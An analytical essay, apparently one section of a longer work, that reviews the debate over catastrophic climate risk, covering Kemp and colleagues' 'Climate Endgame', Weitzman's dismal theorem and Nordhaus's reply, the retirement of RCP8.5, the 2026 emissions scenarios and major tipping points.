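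Readers of the summary disagreed about how much confidence the evidence allows. One reader recommended the IPCC over the report, which they thought relied in places on outdated or mistaken papers. They also warned that a lack of consensus that extreme effects are likely does not mean there is a consensus that they are unlikely. Another replied that the IPCC says little about extinction either way.

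A third reader accepted the general conclusion but did not see how such reasoning could make anyone more than 99.9% sure, or how Halstead could put the chance of runaway warming below 1 in 100,000. Someone who had said it was easy to prove that climate change is not an existential risk then gave their own estimate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The two decided they agreed about almost everything except whether a risk of that size should count as existential.

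## The case that global catastrophe is plausible and too little studied

"Climate Endgame", an article published by eleven researchers in August 2022, called for more research on a range of disasters, from the loss of a tenth of humanity to extinction. It also supplied the definitions of collapse and catastrophe given earlier. Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk led the group, which included Johan Rockström and Timothy Lenton, whom Shellenberger had pressed about four degrees of warming and tipping points.

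Kemp and colleagues argue that a global catastrophe is plausible, that scientists have mostly avoided studying it, and that sensible planning requires knowing the worst cases. They do not estimate how likely such a catastrophe is. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios* (2022), Joeri Rogelj of Imperial College London welcomed the article but noted that it offers no answers or new data yet.

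### Four reasons for concern

The first reason is that changes in climate played some part in the collapse or transformation of many past societies and in all five mass extinctions. Kemp and colleagues add that carbon is now entering the air faster than at any known time in the geological past. In the IPCC's worst scenarios, the 22nd century would be as hot as the early Eocene, reversing 50 million years of cooling in two centuries.

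This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a list of societies that collapsed when the climate changed does not show how many survived similar changes. Kemp and colleagues themselves urge caution about premodern cases, since modern trade can bring food to a region whose harvest fails. But they point out that a trading network in which a few hubs supply everyone has its own weaknesses.

Their second reason is that climate change could set off other disasters, such as wars or outbreaks of disease. They imagine "warm wars", in which great powers fight over shrinking carbon budgets or over attempts to cool the planet, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. If a war stopped the spraying, the warming it had hidden would return very quickly. The worst result of spraying might therefore be worse than that of the warming it offset, even if the most likely result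 is better.

The third reason is that several systems could fail together. A cyclone might cut off a city's electricity just before a heatwave, and the two together could kill people who would have survived either one alone. Kemp and colleagues call a chain of linked harms a risk cascade, and compare a possible climate crisis with the financial crisis of 2007-08, which spread from country to country. A food shortage is one obvious way a cascade could start. They cite a study in which the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production in the four leading maize regions rises from 7% at two degrees of warming to 86% at four. If governments responded by banning food exports, importing countries would go short even if the world still had enough.

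Finally, climate change could make it harder to recover from another disaster. Survivors of a nuclear war, for example, would have to grow food in a hotter and less stable climate, with few of the means people now have to cope with it. The group calls this a latent risk. Shellenberger's figures on falling disaster deaths don't measure this risk, because they come from a world with working governments and trade. How much it adds to the total danger depends on how likely the other disaster is, which climate research can't establish.

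### Two billion people in extreme heat

Kemp and colleagues also mapped the very hot places where people might live. The average annual temperature now exceeds 29 degrees on only 0.8% of the Earth's land. About 30 million people live there, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. They project that about 2 billion people could live in places that hot by around 2070.

For this they used SSP3-7.0, a scenario of medium-high emissions in which the world is 2.8 degrees warmer by about 2070, and a projection of rapid population growth. They found a striking overlap between the map and an index of weak states. They also marked the capitals of nuclear powers and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs.

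The 2 billion figure counts people exposed to heat, not deaths. An annual average of 29 degrees is extremely hot, but 30 million people already live in such places. The projection also assumes that people will not move away, and the index measures how fragile states were in 2021 rather than how fragile they will be in 2070. The map is good evidence that a high-emissions world would put enormous pressure on some of its poorest countries, but it does not show that they would collapse or that a collapse there would spread.

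### How fat tails change the odds

The group's case for looking at unlikely outcomes rests partly on fat tails, which Gleick had also invoked against Shellenberger. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, gave a simple demonstration in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011). He fitted two curves for climate sensitivity to the same two probabilities: an even chance of at least 3 degrees and a 15% chance of at least 4.5 degrees. One was a normal curve and the other a Pareto curve, the standard example of a fat tail.

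| Warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide | Chance with a fat tail | Chance with a normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 degrees | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| At least 4.5 degrees | 1 in 7 | 1 in 7 |
| At least 6 degrees | 1 in 17 | 1 in 50 |
| At least 10 degrees | 1 in 70 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| At least 12 degrees | 1 in 125 | 1 in 3 billion |

On the Pareto curve, a temperature rise twice as large is always about eight times less likely. On the normal curve, the odds fall faster and faster as the rise gets larger, so a rise of ten degrees is about 20,000 times less likely than on the Pareto curve. Scientists know most about the middle of the range, where the two curves agree, and that knowledge does little to help them determine which tail is right.

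Weitzman called this kind of curve-fitting "little more than conjectural speculation". His figures are also dated. The IPCC now gives 2.5 to 4 degrees as the likely range for climate sensitivity, though ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost are still very uncertain.

### The dismal theorem

In an earlier paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman derived what he called the dismal theorem, which concerns how much people today should give up to protect future generations from ruin.

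Economists assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to someone who consumes less. How much more depends on a number they call risk aversion. If it is 2, a common choice, halving people's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable to them.

Suppose there is a series of ever worse futures, each with half the consumption of the one before. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is the sum of its value in each future multiplied by that future's probability. The value quadruples from one future to the next. If each future is one-eighth as likely as the last, each adds half as much to the sum as the one before, and the total is finite. But if each future is half as likely as the last, each adds twice as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

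Let *a* be risk aversion, and suppose that each halving of consumption divides the probability by 2^*k*, so a low *k* means a fat tail. Each halving then adds 2^(*a* − *k*) times as much to the total as the one before, and the total is finite only if *k* is greater than *a*.

In Weitzman's own version the tail is fatter still. He supposed that the growth of consumption follows a normal curve, but that people have to estimate the curve's width from limited data. This uncertainty makes the tails fatter. Going from ten halvings of consumption to twenty might make a future a thousand times less likely, but it would make an extra unit of consumption about a million times more valuable. Far enough into the tail, the value always rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite no matter how much data people have collected.

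Weitzman did not take this result literally, since it would mean giving up almost everything now to leave a little more for the future. He limited the worst possible loss by putting a price on the survival of civilisation, much as economists value a human life by what people pay to reduce small risks of death. He calculated that if the price per person is 1,000 times yearly consumption, it is worth giving up about 83% of consumption to remove a 0.5% chance that civilisation ends. With a price of 100 times yearly consumption, which is closer to the usual value of a single life, the same formula gives 33%. Nobody knows which price is right, and Weitzman's main point is that the amount worth giving up depends heavily on it.

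He concluded that climate policy resembles insurance. If one adviser tells a homeowner to skip fire insurance because few such houses burn down, and another recommends full cover, the homeowner shouldn't choose between them at random, because one mistake would cost far more than the other. Waiting to see how hot it gets is risky because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long. If its concentration peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 a century later and 500 after a thousand years.

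### Nordhaus's objection

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (not Ted Nordhaus, Shellenberger's former colleague) replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed this criticism in a draft paper, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), arguing that if ruin is infinitely bad, the world should spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid, however small the chance that it will hit. Because no society behaves like this, he concluded, the loss must have a limit.

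Nordhaus also thought the tail had an upper limit. He used Antarctic ice cores to estimate that climate sensitivity could not exceed about 12 degrees, and cutting off the curve there removes the infinity. He added that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing people did could prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes would give no reason to prefer one policy to another.

He then estimated how fat the tail of economic disasters has been, using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Taking *k* as roughly 3, he concluded that risk aversion would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which is higher than economists normally find. The threshold should apparently be 3 on the definition of the exponent used above, because his formula and his estimates define it slightly differently. For collapses of more than 70% he estimated *k* at about 2.4, with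 a wide margin of error, so the theorem might apply even with a risk aversion of 2. But the most extreme of these cases all come from Liberia, and a collapse in one country is a poor guide to a worldwide collapse.

Weitzman had answered the first round of criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He wrote that removing the infinity is easy, but that the result then depends on exactly where one cuts off the tail or limits the loss. The jump from 33% to 83% is an example. Nordhaus accepted that economists must take care to include extreme events.

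Weitzman's argument is the more convincing one here, but his theorem proves less than people sometimes suppose. It shows that anyone who leaves the worst outcomes out of a cost-benefit calculation needs a reason, but it doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe. Weitzman himself said that his ideas did not necessarily support the view that the world is heading for a meltdown, and that the worst extremes would probably never happen. He thought ten degrees of warming would take centuries and would threaten civilisation, though perhaps not the survival of the species.

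### Neglected or overused?

Kemp and colleagues argue that catastrophe is little studied partly because governments have set targets of 1.5 and 2 degrees, so scientists study those temperatures. They add that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama" and that harms that spread from one system to another are difficult to model. In one review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 discussed more extreme effects or wider consequences such as famine, migration and conflict. None of the IPCC's fourteen special reports was about catastrophic climate change, and Kemp and colleagues want one that is.

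Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophic outcomes but denied that the field had neglected them. The high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 and its successor, which scenario developers have since judged implausible, accounted for about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's last two reports on climate impacts. Pielke, the political scientist whose work on disaster costs Shellenberger relies on, went further in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?* He wrote of catastrophic scenarios, "We love them," and found that about twenty new studies a day used RCP8.5 or its successor in 2022.

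Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. A study of wheat yields under RCP8.5 uses extreme emissions, but it reveals little about catastrophe unless someone traces the effects of the lost wheat through prices and export bans to governments. Nigel Arnell, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, told the Science Media Centre that there were more studies of high emissions than Kemp and colleagues had recognised, but that most dealt with direct impacts rather than cascading risks. Arnell's answer seems the fairest, because researchers have often used extreme emissions scenarios but have seldom studied how a society might break down.

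Another critic, Kelman, pointed to older research on disasters. In *Reply to Kelman*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) agreed that scholars had written about the fall of societies since at least the 18th century, but said that few had considered human extinction and that systematic work on it largely began in the 1990s.

Some researchers agreed that catastrophic climate risks were neglected but objected to the proposal to study them more. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, feared that such research might make climate change look unsolvable. They wanted to give priority to helping communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people find their own solutions. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, saw no conflict between the two programmes, since a risk is only a probability and people can change it. Burgess and colleagues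 also worried that apocalyptic predictions could help to justify despotism.

### Extreme warming without extreme emissions

Burgess and colleagues also objected to SSP3-7.0, the scenario behind the figure of 2 billion people. In that scenario, the world in 2100 relies heavily on coal and has no climate policy, which they consider implausible. They suggest SSP2-4.5 as a more believable high case, for which the IPCC gives a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5 degrees of warming by 2100.

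Kemp and colleagues wrote that the world was on course for between 2.1 and 3.9 degrees of warming. Pielke found that this range came from a study with emissions data only up to 2015, and that a more recent analysis gave 2.9 degrees. In their reply, Kemp and colleagues conceded that emissions as high as those in SSP3-7.0 appear unlikely. But they argued that the same temperatures could still occur if the climate responded more strongly than expected, or if people kept emitting for longer, since warming could continue after 2100.

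Both sides are partly right. The map of extreme heat assumes faster warming and a larger population than now seem likely, so its figure of 2 billion people exposed by 2070 is better read as a bad case than as a forecast. But three degrees by 2100, the threshold Kemp and colleagues set for extreme climate change, falls within the range Burgess and colleagues put forward. Warming could therefore be extreme by this definition without unlikely emissions, though four or five degrees this century would probably require them.

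High warming would not necessarily be a catastrophe, either. Burgess and colleagues cite estimates that warming within their range would make the world's output in 2100 2% to 15% lower than it would otherwise be. Even in a pessimistic scenario, average income in most countries would more than double from today's level.

Kemp and colleagues reply that the economic models behind such figures have well-known flaws. In an extreme example from Weitzman, a damage formula from William Nordhaus's model puts the loss from ten degrees of warming at 19% of output. An economy that would otherwise grow to 55 times its present size over two centuries would still reach 44 times. Weitzman acknowledges that Nordhaus never meant the formula for such high temperatures. The estimates that Burgess and colleagues use are for much milder warming and deserve more trust, but one of Halstead's critics pointed out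 that most such economic models leave out war and mass migration.

The reply also stresses that the danger depends on how fragile societies are and how people react, as well as on the temperature. A catastrophe could therefore occur at fairly low warming, and strong institutions could prevent one at higher warming.

### The five layers

To show how dangers add up, Kemp and colleagues divide the risk into five layers: human emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts of climate change, the fragility of societies, and human responses. If each layer independently has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome, the chance that all five do is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. That leaves about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

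Pielke called this a simple mathematical mistake and said the group should have multiplied the five chances of failure, which gives 1 in 10 billion. His figure is right if all five layers have to fail to cause a catastrophe, but if a failure in any one layer is enough, the chance is 5%.

The true requirement probably lies in between. Very high emissions would do little harm if the climate hardly responded to them, so a failure in the first layer is not enough by itself. But a nuclear war over a minor climate dispute would be a catastrophe even if the first three layers had turned out well. The chance of a catastrophe is about 1 in 1,000 if it takes two failures and about 1 in 100,000 if it takes three.

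These figures change if the layers affect one another, as Kemp and colleagues say they do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world becomes generally unstable, and that each layer has a 10% chance of failing if it does and no chance otherwise. Each layer is still 99% safe overall, but failures are now more likely to happen together.

| Layers that must fail | If the layers are independent | If failures cluster as in the example |
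|---|---|---|
| At least one | 1 in 20 | 1 in 24 |
| At least two | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 120 |
| At least three | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| At least four | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 22,000 |
| All five | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 million |

Clustering makes several failures at once much more likely, which counts heavily against Pielke's figure, but it makes at least one failure slightly less likely. Kemp and colleagues mention dependence as though it would strengthen their result, but 5% is already the highest possible chance of at least one failure if each of the five layers is 99% safe. If the layers always failed together, that chance would be 1%, the same as the chance of all five failing.

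The 99% figure is an assumption with no evidence behind it. If each layer were 99.9% safe, the chance that at least one fails would be about 0.5%, and if each were 95% safe, it would be about 23%. Kemp and colleagues don't specify a period for these chances either. Their calculation is a useful reminder that small risks can accumulate, but neither it nor Pielke's is an estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe.

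### From warming to collapse

A real estimate would need evidence for each step from a hotter climate to a breakdown of society. *Climate Change, Health and Existential Risks to Civilization*, an earlier review of research published between 1989 and 2013, concludes that a heatwave is unlikely to bring down civilisation, or even ruin an economy for a decade, unless social causes also contribute. As a possible example, the review gives the theory that a series of heatwaves damaged crops in Syria, drove people from their homes and so contributed to the civil war that began in 2011.

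Kemp and colleagues cite a later attempt to map such routes, based on 41 studies linking climate change and food shortages to deaths, conflict and emigration. Work of this kind can show that separate links exist, but not how often one leads to the next or how many societies stop the process along the way. Droughts have raised food prices, and higher food prices have led to riots, but no chain of such events has ever killed a quarter of humanity.

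The philosophers Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches (2023) have since put the conclusion more strongly. In *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, they argue that the worldwide collapse of civilisation this century is "a non-negligible risk". That phrase could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, so someone who accepts Halstead's low estimates for extinction could agree with it. The ecologists Peñuelas and Nogué (2023), in *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies*, mostly repeat the reasons Kemp and colleagues gave for the lack of research. Their support shows that the concern has spread, but it isn't independent evidence of the danger.

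Kemp and colleagues suggest adapting models that economists built to understand the 2007-08 crisis. Researchers could run the same set of imagined disasters through each model to see which regions would run short of food or money, and what would happen if governments then banned exports. Kemp and colleagues expect this to give only rough probabilities.

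## How much warming to expect, and which tipping points it could cross

How hot the world gets depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, how much of it stays in the air and how strongly the climate responds. Shellenberger expected warming to peak between two and three degrees, while Rockström was discussing four degrees when he questioned how many people the planet could support. Four degrees this century now looks much less likely than it did a decade ago, mainly because researchers expect lower emissions. But several tipping points may lie below two degrees.

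### From emissions to degrees

Future emissions depend on choices that nobody has made yet, but even a known path of emissions would leave the eventual temperature uncertain.

Oceans, plants and soils absorb roughly half of the carbon dioxide that people emit. Warmer water holds less of the gas and warmer soil releases carbon faster, so this share may shrink as the planet heats up. Researchers call such effects carbon-cycle feedbacks.

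Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is also uncertain. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) uses a central value of 3 degrees, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 5.1 degrees.

Each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually adds about the same amount of warming, which is called the climate sensitivity. If *S* is this sensitivity and *C* is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm), the eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone is roughly *S* × log₂(*C*/280), where 280 is the level before industrialisation. At 600 ppm, this gives 2.2 degrees if the sensitivity is 2, 3.3 if it is 3, and 5.6 if it is 5.1.

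If the oceans and soils absorb less carbon than expected and the concentration reaches 650 ppm instead, warming increases by about 0.2 degrees with a sensitivity of 2, and by about 0.6 with a sensitivity of 5.1. A weak carbon sink adds the most warming when sensitivity is high, which helps explain why the range of warming estimates extends further above the central estimate than below it.

The formula gives the final temperature, but only part of the warming arrives by 2100 because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm. A very sensitive climate takes the longest to reach its final temperature, so estimates of warming by 2100 vary less than estimates of sensitivity.

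Hausfather combined these uncertainties by running each scenario 841 times through a simple climate model. Each run used a different combination of climate properties, such as sensitivity, and together the runs had to match observed warming and ocean heating. The resulting range covers uncertainty about how the climate will respond in a given scenario, but not about what people will do, because the scenario developers assign no probabilities to the scenarios. Estimating the overall chance of reaching four degrees therefore requires first deciding how likely each scenario is.

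### How a worst case became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 dominated research on climate impacts for more than a decade. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, traces much of the confusion about it to a shortcut researchers took when creating it. Climate modellers needed new scenarios by 2010, in time for the IPCC's next assessment, and could run only a few because their models are slow. Researchers therefore chose four levels of extra heating for 2100 and found one path of emissions leading to each. The highest level, 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, gave RCP8.5 its number. The researchers planned to add consistent accounts of how population, wealth and technology might change by 2012, but didn't publish them until 2017.

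To reach 8.5 watts, the modellers assumed that the population would grow fast, technology would progress slowly, and by 2100 people would burn about 6.5 times as much coal as they did in 2019. They also assumed that people would turn coal into vehicle fuel as oil ran short.

Detlef van Vuuren, the Dutch scientist who led the work, and his colleagues described RCP8.5 as a "very high baseline" scenario. A baseline is a scenario without climate policy, and about 90% of the baselines then available had less heating. But RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so researchers tended to use it to show what would happen if governments did nothing. Keywan Riahi, who led the paper describing it, had also called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario". He meant the high end of business as usual, but hundreds of papers dropped the qualification. Riahi later said he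 wished he had been clearer.

Critics focused on the coal. In the 1990s, known reserves seemed large enough to last at least 300 years at the current rate of use, and energy modellers treated coal as an almost unlimited fallback. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016), in *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, pointed out that better surveys had since cut the estimates of reserves by two-thirds. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, traced the assumption to a 1997 theory that had not been tested against evidence. According to the theory, mining gets cheaper as people do more of it, so more and more of the coal in the ground becomes worth digging up.

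Experts still disagreed widely about how likely RCP8.5 was. Hausfather reported in 2019 that energy specialists in one survey gave it a 5% chance, even without climate policy. In another study, William Nordhaus and his co-authors put the chance of exceeding it at 35%. Van Vuuren thought it was still possible, but less likely than when he and his colleagues had published it.

In 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters, an emissions researcher based in Norway, urged scientists in *Nature* to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. The IPCC wrote a year later that the likelihood of such high emissions "is considered low". But it kept using that scenario's successor, SSP5-8.5, which assumes a smaller population and faster economic growth than the original, but also vast coal use.

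In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, published in April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) dropped SSP5-8.5 from the scenarios that climate modellers will run for the IPCC's next assessment. They wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, pointed out that this judgement came from the scenario developers, although President Trump had announced it as an admission by the IPCC.

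They call a scenario "plausible" if it has a non-negligible chance of happening, and they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. They leave the effects of climate change on people and economies out of the scenarios so that other researchers can add them without counting them twice. As a result, even their highest-emissions scenario describes an economy that keeps growing and burning fuel, unharmed by the heat.

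### The scenarios of September 2026

The developers released the emissions data on 1 September, and Hausfather calculated the warming. The table gives his central estimates with 90% ranges, including the retired SSP5-8.5 for comparison.

| Scenario | What happens | Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024-2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (retired) | Rapid growth powered by coal, no climate policy | About 7,600 | About 4.7 |
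| High | Governments roll back climate policies | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6 to 4.4) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2 to 3.9) |
| High-to-low | High emissions until mid-century, then net zero by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1 to 4.0) |
| Medium-to-low | Current policies until 2040, then cuts to net zero by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7 to 3.3) |
| Low | Cuts intended to keep warming likely below 2 degrees | 673 | 1.8 (1.3 to 2.7) |
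| Low-to-negative | Slower cuts, then very large removals from the air | 384 | 1.7 (1.2 to 2.5) |
| Very low | The fastest cuts the developers found plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.5) |

Under SSP5-8.5, warming of four degrees by 2100 was more likely than not. Under current policies, the chance is about 3%. It rises to about 25% by 2150, and eventually to about 50% if emissions continue, because the planet keeps warming as long as people add carbon dioxide to the air. If governments roll back their policies, the chance of passing four degrees by 2150 is about 60%, and the chance of passing five is about 20%. Retiring SSP5-8.5 has therefore mostly moved very high temperatures later in the projections rather than ruling them out.

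The table's central estimate for warming in 2100 under current policies falls just inside Shellenberger's forecast range for peak warming, but the world would pass three degrees around 2110 and keep warming. Governments would probably have to do more than they do now for warming to peak within his range.

Kemp and colleagues' map of two billion people in extreme heat assumed 2.8 degrees of warming by about 2070. The new scenarios weaken that projection because their central estimate under current policies doesn't reach 2.8 degrees until around 2090.

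A projection based on current policies is not a forecast, and other groups calculate the effect of those policies differently. Climate Action Tracker, which monitors governments' pledges and policies, estimates 2.6 degrees of warming. Pielke regards the medium scenario as rather high. In *The Retreat Continues* (2026), he suggests treating the medium-to-low and medium scenarios as the ends of a reference range, from 2.3 to 3 degrees. *New global emission scenarios*, a statement from Van Vuuren's institution, Utrecht University, gives more weight to high warming. It argues that more than four degrees by 2100 remains possible with high emissions, because the climate may be more sensitive than the best estimates and recent warming has been faster than scientists expected.

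Better models may widen the ranges. In earlier rounds, every climate model used the same prescribed concentrations of carbon dioxide, which hid most of the uncertainty about the carbon cycle. Many models will now calculate concentrations from emissions. An earlier experiment of this kind with RCP8.5 gave concentrations 44 ppm higher on average, though this raised the heating by only about 3%.

Staying below 1.5 degrees throughout is no longer plausible. Even in the very low scenario, at the other end of the table, warming peaks at about 1.8 degrees around mid-century and then falls. That would require people to remove 655 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2150, about 16 years of present emissions.

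### How much of the fall is real progress?

The central estimate of warming under current policies is about 1.7 degrees lower than in the old worst case, RCP8.5. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster attribute only about 0.7 degrees of this difference to progress in policy and technology. They reason that the world was probably never on course for RCP8.5, so the 2.8 degrees they expect under current policies should be compared with the average of the published baselines, about 3.5 degrees. They stress that nobody can know what would have happened without that progress.

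Pielke begins his argument in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* with his son, who grew from five feet to six between the ages of 12 and 16. If Pielke had assumed that this growth would continue, he would have expected his son to be nine feet tall at 28. When his son stopped growing at six foot two, it would have been silly to credit a balanced diet with keeping him from reaching nine feet.

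Pielke argues that RCP8.5 was equally implausible from the start. It required about five times the world's proven coal reserves and a large industry making liquid fuel from coal. The modellers also had to assume that solar panels would stop getting cheaper at their usual pace, although prices had been falling for decades. Pielke thinks they should have expected that trend to continue. Hausfather and colleagues reply that government support had helped produce it.

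Pielke's case against RCP8.5 is strong, but it doesn't refute the estimate of 0.7 degrees, because Hausfather and colleagues don't start from that scenario. His better objection is that all the old scenarios assumed a return to coal, so their average may also be too high. Before the 2015 Paris climate agreement, however, the International Energy Agency and Climate Action Tracker had independently expected 3.5 and 3.6 degrees of warming. Their analysts could have made the same mistake about coal, but the similarity of the estimates makes 0.7 degrees a reasonable estimate of progress.

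Ord, too, distinguished between danger that people have removed and danger that never existed. By Hausfather and colleagues' figures, the danger that never existed is the larger part, accounting for about one degree of the 1.7.

### Thresholds the world may reach anyway

A lower worst case does little to reduce the risk of crossing tipping points at 1.5 or 2 degrees, because under current policies the world passes 1.5 degrees around 2030 and 2 degrees around 2050.

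*Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025), by 160 researchers, is the most recent broad assessment. Shellenberger had pressed its lead editor, Timothy Lenton, on the difference between "might" and "when". Lenton and his colleagues now say that warm-water coral reefs are already passing their tipping point. Their central estimate for that point is 1.2 degrees of warming, and the world has warmed by about 1.4. Hundreds of millions of people depend on reefs for their livelihoods, but losing the reefs would not directly endanger people elsewhere.

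The table compares the tipping points that matter most to the argument about catastrophe. The thresholds are rough central estimates, and the times show how long each change would take once it had begun.

| System | Approximate threshold | Time to unfold | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 degrees | Centuries to millennia | Several metres of sea-level rise |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 degrees | A thousand years or more | Up to seven metres of sea-level rise |
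| Permafrost on land | 1.5 degrees, in some regions | Decades to centuries | Extra warming |
| Amazon rainforest | Below 2 degrees if deforestation continues | Decades | Loss of rain and wildlife, extra warming |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 2 degrees, very uncertain | Decades to a century or more | Failed harvests |
| Low clouds over the oceans | About 1,200 ppm of carbon dioxide | Years to decades | About eight degrees of extra warming |

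### Ice

The Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets can collapse for different reasons. Greenland's ice is up to three kilometres thick, so its surface is high and cold. As the surface melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock below sea level that slopes downwards inland. When warm seawater melts the edge, the ice retreats onto deeper ground, where it is thicker and flows into the sea more quickly.

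Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, a summary of the same assessment, expresses high confidence that both ice sheets have such thresholds and says they have been at risk since at least one degree of warming. Parts of them may already have passed the point of no return.

The danger depends mostly on how fast the sea rises. If West Antarctica added four metres over a thousand years, it would raise the sea by four millimetres a year, close to today's total rate. If it added four metres over two hundred years, it would raise the sea by two metres a century, almost twice the 1.1 metres that Oppenheimer called unmanageable. Even then, people would have decades to move, so the ice sheets are a much greater threat to cities and whole island states than to the survival of a large share of humanity.

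Ice sheets change slowly, so one may survive a few decades above its threshold if temperatures then fall, but a coral reef will not. The fate of the ice depends mostly on how long the world stays above 1.5 degrees of warming and where the temperature finally settles. The assessment favors a final level below one degree.

### Frozen ground and forest

Permafrost, the permanently frozen ground of the far north, holds more carbon than the atmosphere. When it thaws, microbes break down the old plant matter in it and release carbon dioxide and methane. The 2025 assessment reports medium confidence in regional tipping points, at which thaw in one area causes further thaw there, but these are not a single tipping point for the whole Arctic.

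In the new high scenario, people emit about a thousand billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than in the medium one, and the world ends up about 0.4 degrees warmer. Permafrost would have to release about as much as people now emit in 25 years to have a similar effect. That extra warming would make every other danger worse, but it is far short of the runaway greenhouse that could end life on Earth.

The Amazon rainforest makes much of its own rain. Trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, and the wind carries it west, where it falls again. Cutting down trees in one place therefore dries out the forest downwind, and a drier forest burns more easily. Beyond some point, large areas could turn into open woodland or grassland.

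Two years of severe drought have added to the worry since Lenton told Shellenberger that the Amazon was drying. Lenton and colleagues now think that deforestation and less than two degrees of warming could together put the forest at risk of widespread dieback, which would affect more than 100 million people. This risk depends more on local decisions than the other risks on the list do, since Brazil and its neighbours could lower it by protecting the trees.

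### The Atlantic circulation and the monsoons

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water cools, becomes dense, sinks and flows back south at depth. Rain and melting ice make the surface water fresher and lighter, so less of it sinks. Because the current brings the salt that makes the water dense, a weaker current delivers less salt and weakens further.

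In January 2020 Shellenberger could cite the IPCC's view that a shutdown before 2100 was very unlikely. By 2021 the IPCC had only medium confidence that there would be no abrupt collapse this century. The 2025 assessment puts the likely threshold at around two degrees, but it also reports that there are too few models and observations to know how likely a collapse is. Models available in 2022 gave only a 1 to 5% chance even at four degrees, though they probably understated it. Two degrees is best read as a level at which a collapse becomes a serious possibility.

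A collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation would bring severe winters to north-western Europe, which rich countries could probably survive. The greater danger is in the tropics, where a collapse would probably weaken the monsoons of India and West Africa. More than three billion people in South and Southeast Asia depend on monsoon rains. The Indian monsoon may also have its own tipping point, although the evidence for this is limited.

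Of the tipping points that could be crossed below three degrees, this one has the clearest route to deaths on a global scale. Harvests could fail in several regions within the same few decades, too fast for much of the slow adjustment that makes rising seas survivable. It is unclear whether it could cause the two billion deaths in Kemp and colleagues' definition of global catastrophe. The 2025 assessment relies heavily on general research about climate impacts to infer how tipping points would affect people, and it calls for dedicated research on the subject. The death toll would also depend on trade, food reserves and new crops.

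### Clouds

The most extreme possibility is the breakup of the low, flat clouds that cover large parts of the subtropical oceans and reflect sunlight. These clouds last because their tops lose heat to the sky. The cooled air sinks, and this churning draws up moisture from the sea. With enough carbon dioxide and water vapour overhead, the cloud tops lose too little heat to keep up the churning, and the clouds break up.

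The extra eight degrees would add to roughly five degrees of earlier warming, and could plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people. The 1,200 ppm threshold is very uncertain because it comes from detailed simulations of a small patch of atmosphere, and global models represent the clouds involved poorly.

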